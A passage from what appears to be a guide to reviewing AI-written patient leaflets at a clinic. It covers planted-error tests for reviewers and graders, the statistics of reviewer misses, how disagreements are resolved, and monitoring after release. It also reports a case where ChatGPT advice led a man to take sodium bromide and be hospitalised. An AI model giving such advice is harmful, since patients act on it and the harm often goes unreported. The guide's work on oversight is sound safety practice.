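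**Planting errors** works much as it does for graders, with results recorded separately for each type of error. Reviewers should know that the clinic plants errors, but not where they are. The software must block the release of any altered text and restore the original after the review.

If one reviewer misses many planted errors, the clinic should first check how much time that person has for each text. If every reviewer misses deleted warnings, the review procedure is probably at fault. Planted errors cannot show which other errors got past review, so the clinic should also compare some released leaflets with their original drafts, as Yesil recommends for discharge records.

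Two reviewers catch more faults than one, but they miss some of the same ones. If each misses 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 9% will get past both. Kohli's figures for people labelling sentences imply that their errors have a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17, which would raise this to between 11% and 13%. These figures assume that either reviewer can block a leaflet and that neither sees the other's notes. Reviewers with different outlooks will disagree more often, but that can help them find faults, because each may look for something the other ignores.

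When reviewers disagree, someone has to decide, because a leaflet can give only one instruction. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion can resolve differences of outlook, and warn that it may produce false consensus. They recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start, keeping each expert's ratings, and treating disagreement as a sign that closer human oversight is needed. The clinic can follow this advice and still have a named person choose the wording. It should record both verdicts, the reasons and the decision. It can then turn the decision into a precise criterion for the writer model, the grader and future reviewers, so that it doesn't have to settle the same question again.

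### After release

Some faults will still reach readers, and the clinic may never hear about them. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that harm from such information mostly goes unrecorded. It describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation.

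When a drug harms someone, doctors can file an adverse-event report, and a pattern may emerge as reports accumulate. Chatbots have no equivalent system. Only the company that runs the chatbot can see the conversation, and a person it wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with that advice. DeVerna and colleagues argue that people should have a right to their own health conversations with AI systems, and that harmful ones should enter a reporting system like the one for drugs. They do not estimate how much harm goes unrecorded.

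A leaflet is easier to trace than a chatbot conversation if the clinic keeps every version and records who received it. A service that generates a new text for each patient loses this advantage unless it stores every text.

The clinic can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that a leaflet is safe. Suppose a faulty leaflet harms ten people, and each has a 5% chance of connecting the harm with the leaflet and reporting it. The chance that the clinic receives no reports is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

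Each leaflet should carry a version number and a simple way to report a problem, but staff also need to look for harm. At blood test appointments, they can ask patients on lithium which painkillers they take and what they would do if their speech became slurred. When a patient develops lithium toxicity, someone should ask what the patient had read and keep a copy of it. These measures are sensible and cheap, but they are untested.

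| Event | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| Someone reports a possible fault | Withdraw the leaflet while a clinician checks it if the fault could cause serious harm. Look for the same fault in other leaflets and translations. |
| A guideline changes | Have a clinician review every leaflet that relies on it. |
| The writer model or its instructions change | Measure the error rate again, and have clinicians read a larger share of new drafts until the results are in. |
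| The grader changes | Repeat the planted-error test, then run the new grader on leaflets already in use. |
| A reviewer misses a real fault | Add it to the set of planted errors. |

Switching to a new writer model does not change leaflets the clinic has already released, so the switch alone is no reason to review them again. But it may affect how well reviewers agree. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists' ratings for boundaries deviated by 0.92 points on GPT-5's replies, 0.76 on Grok-4's, and less on the other two models'. Reviewers who agreed about one model's drafts may therefore need to settle new questions when the clinic switches to another.
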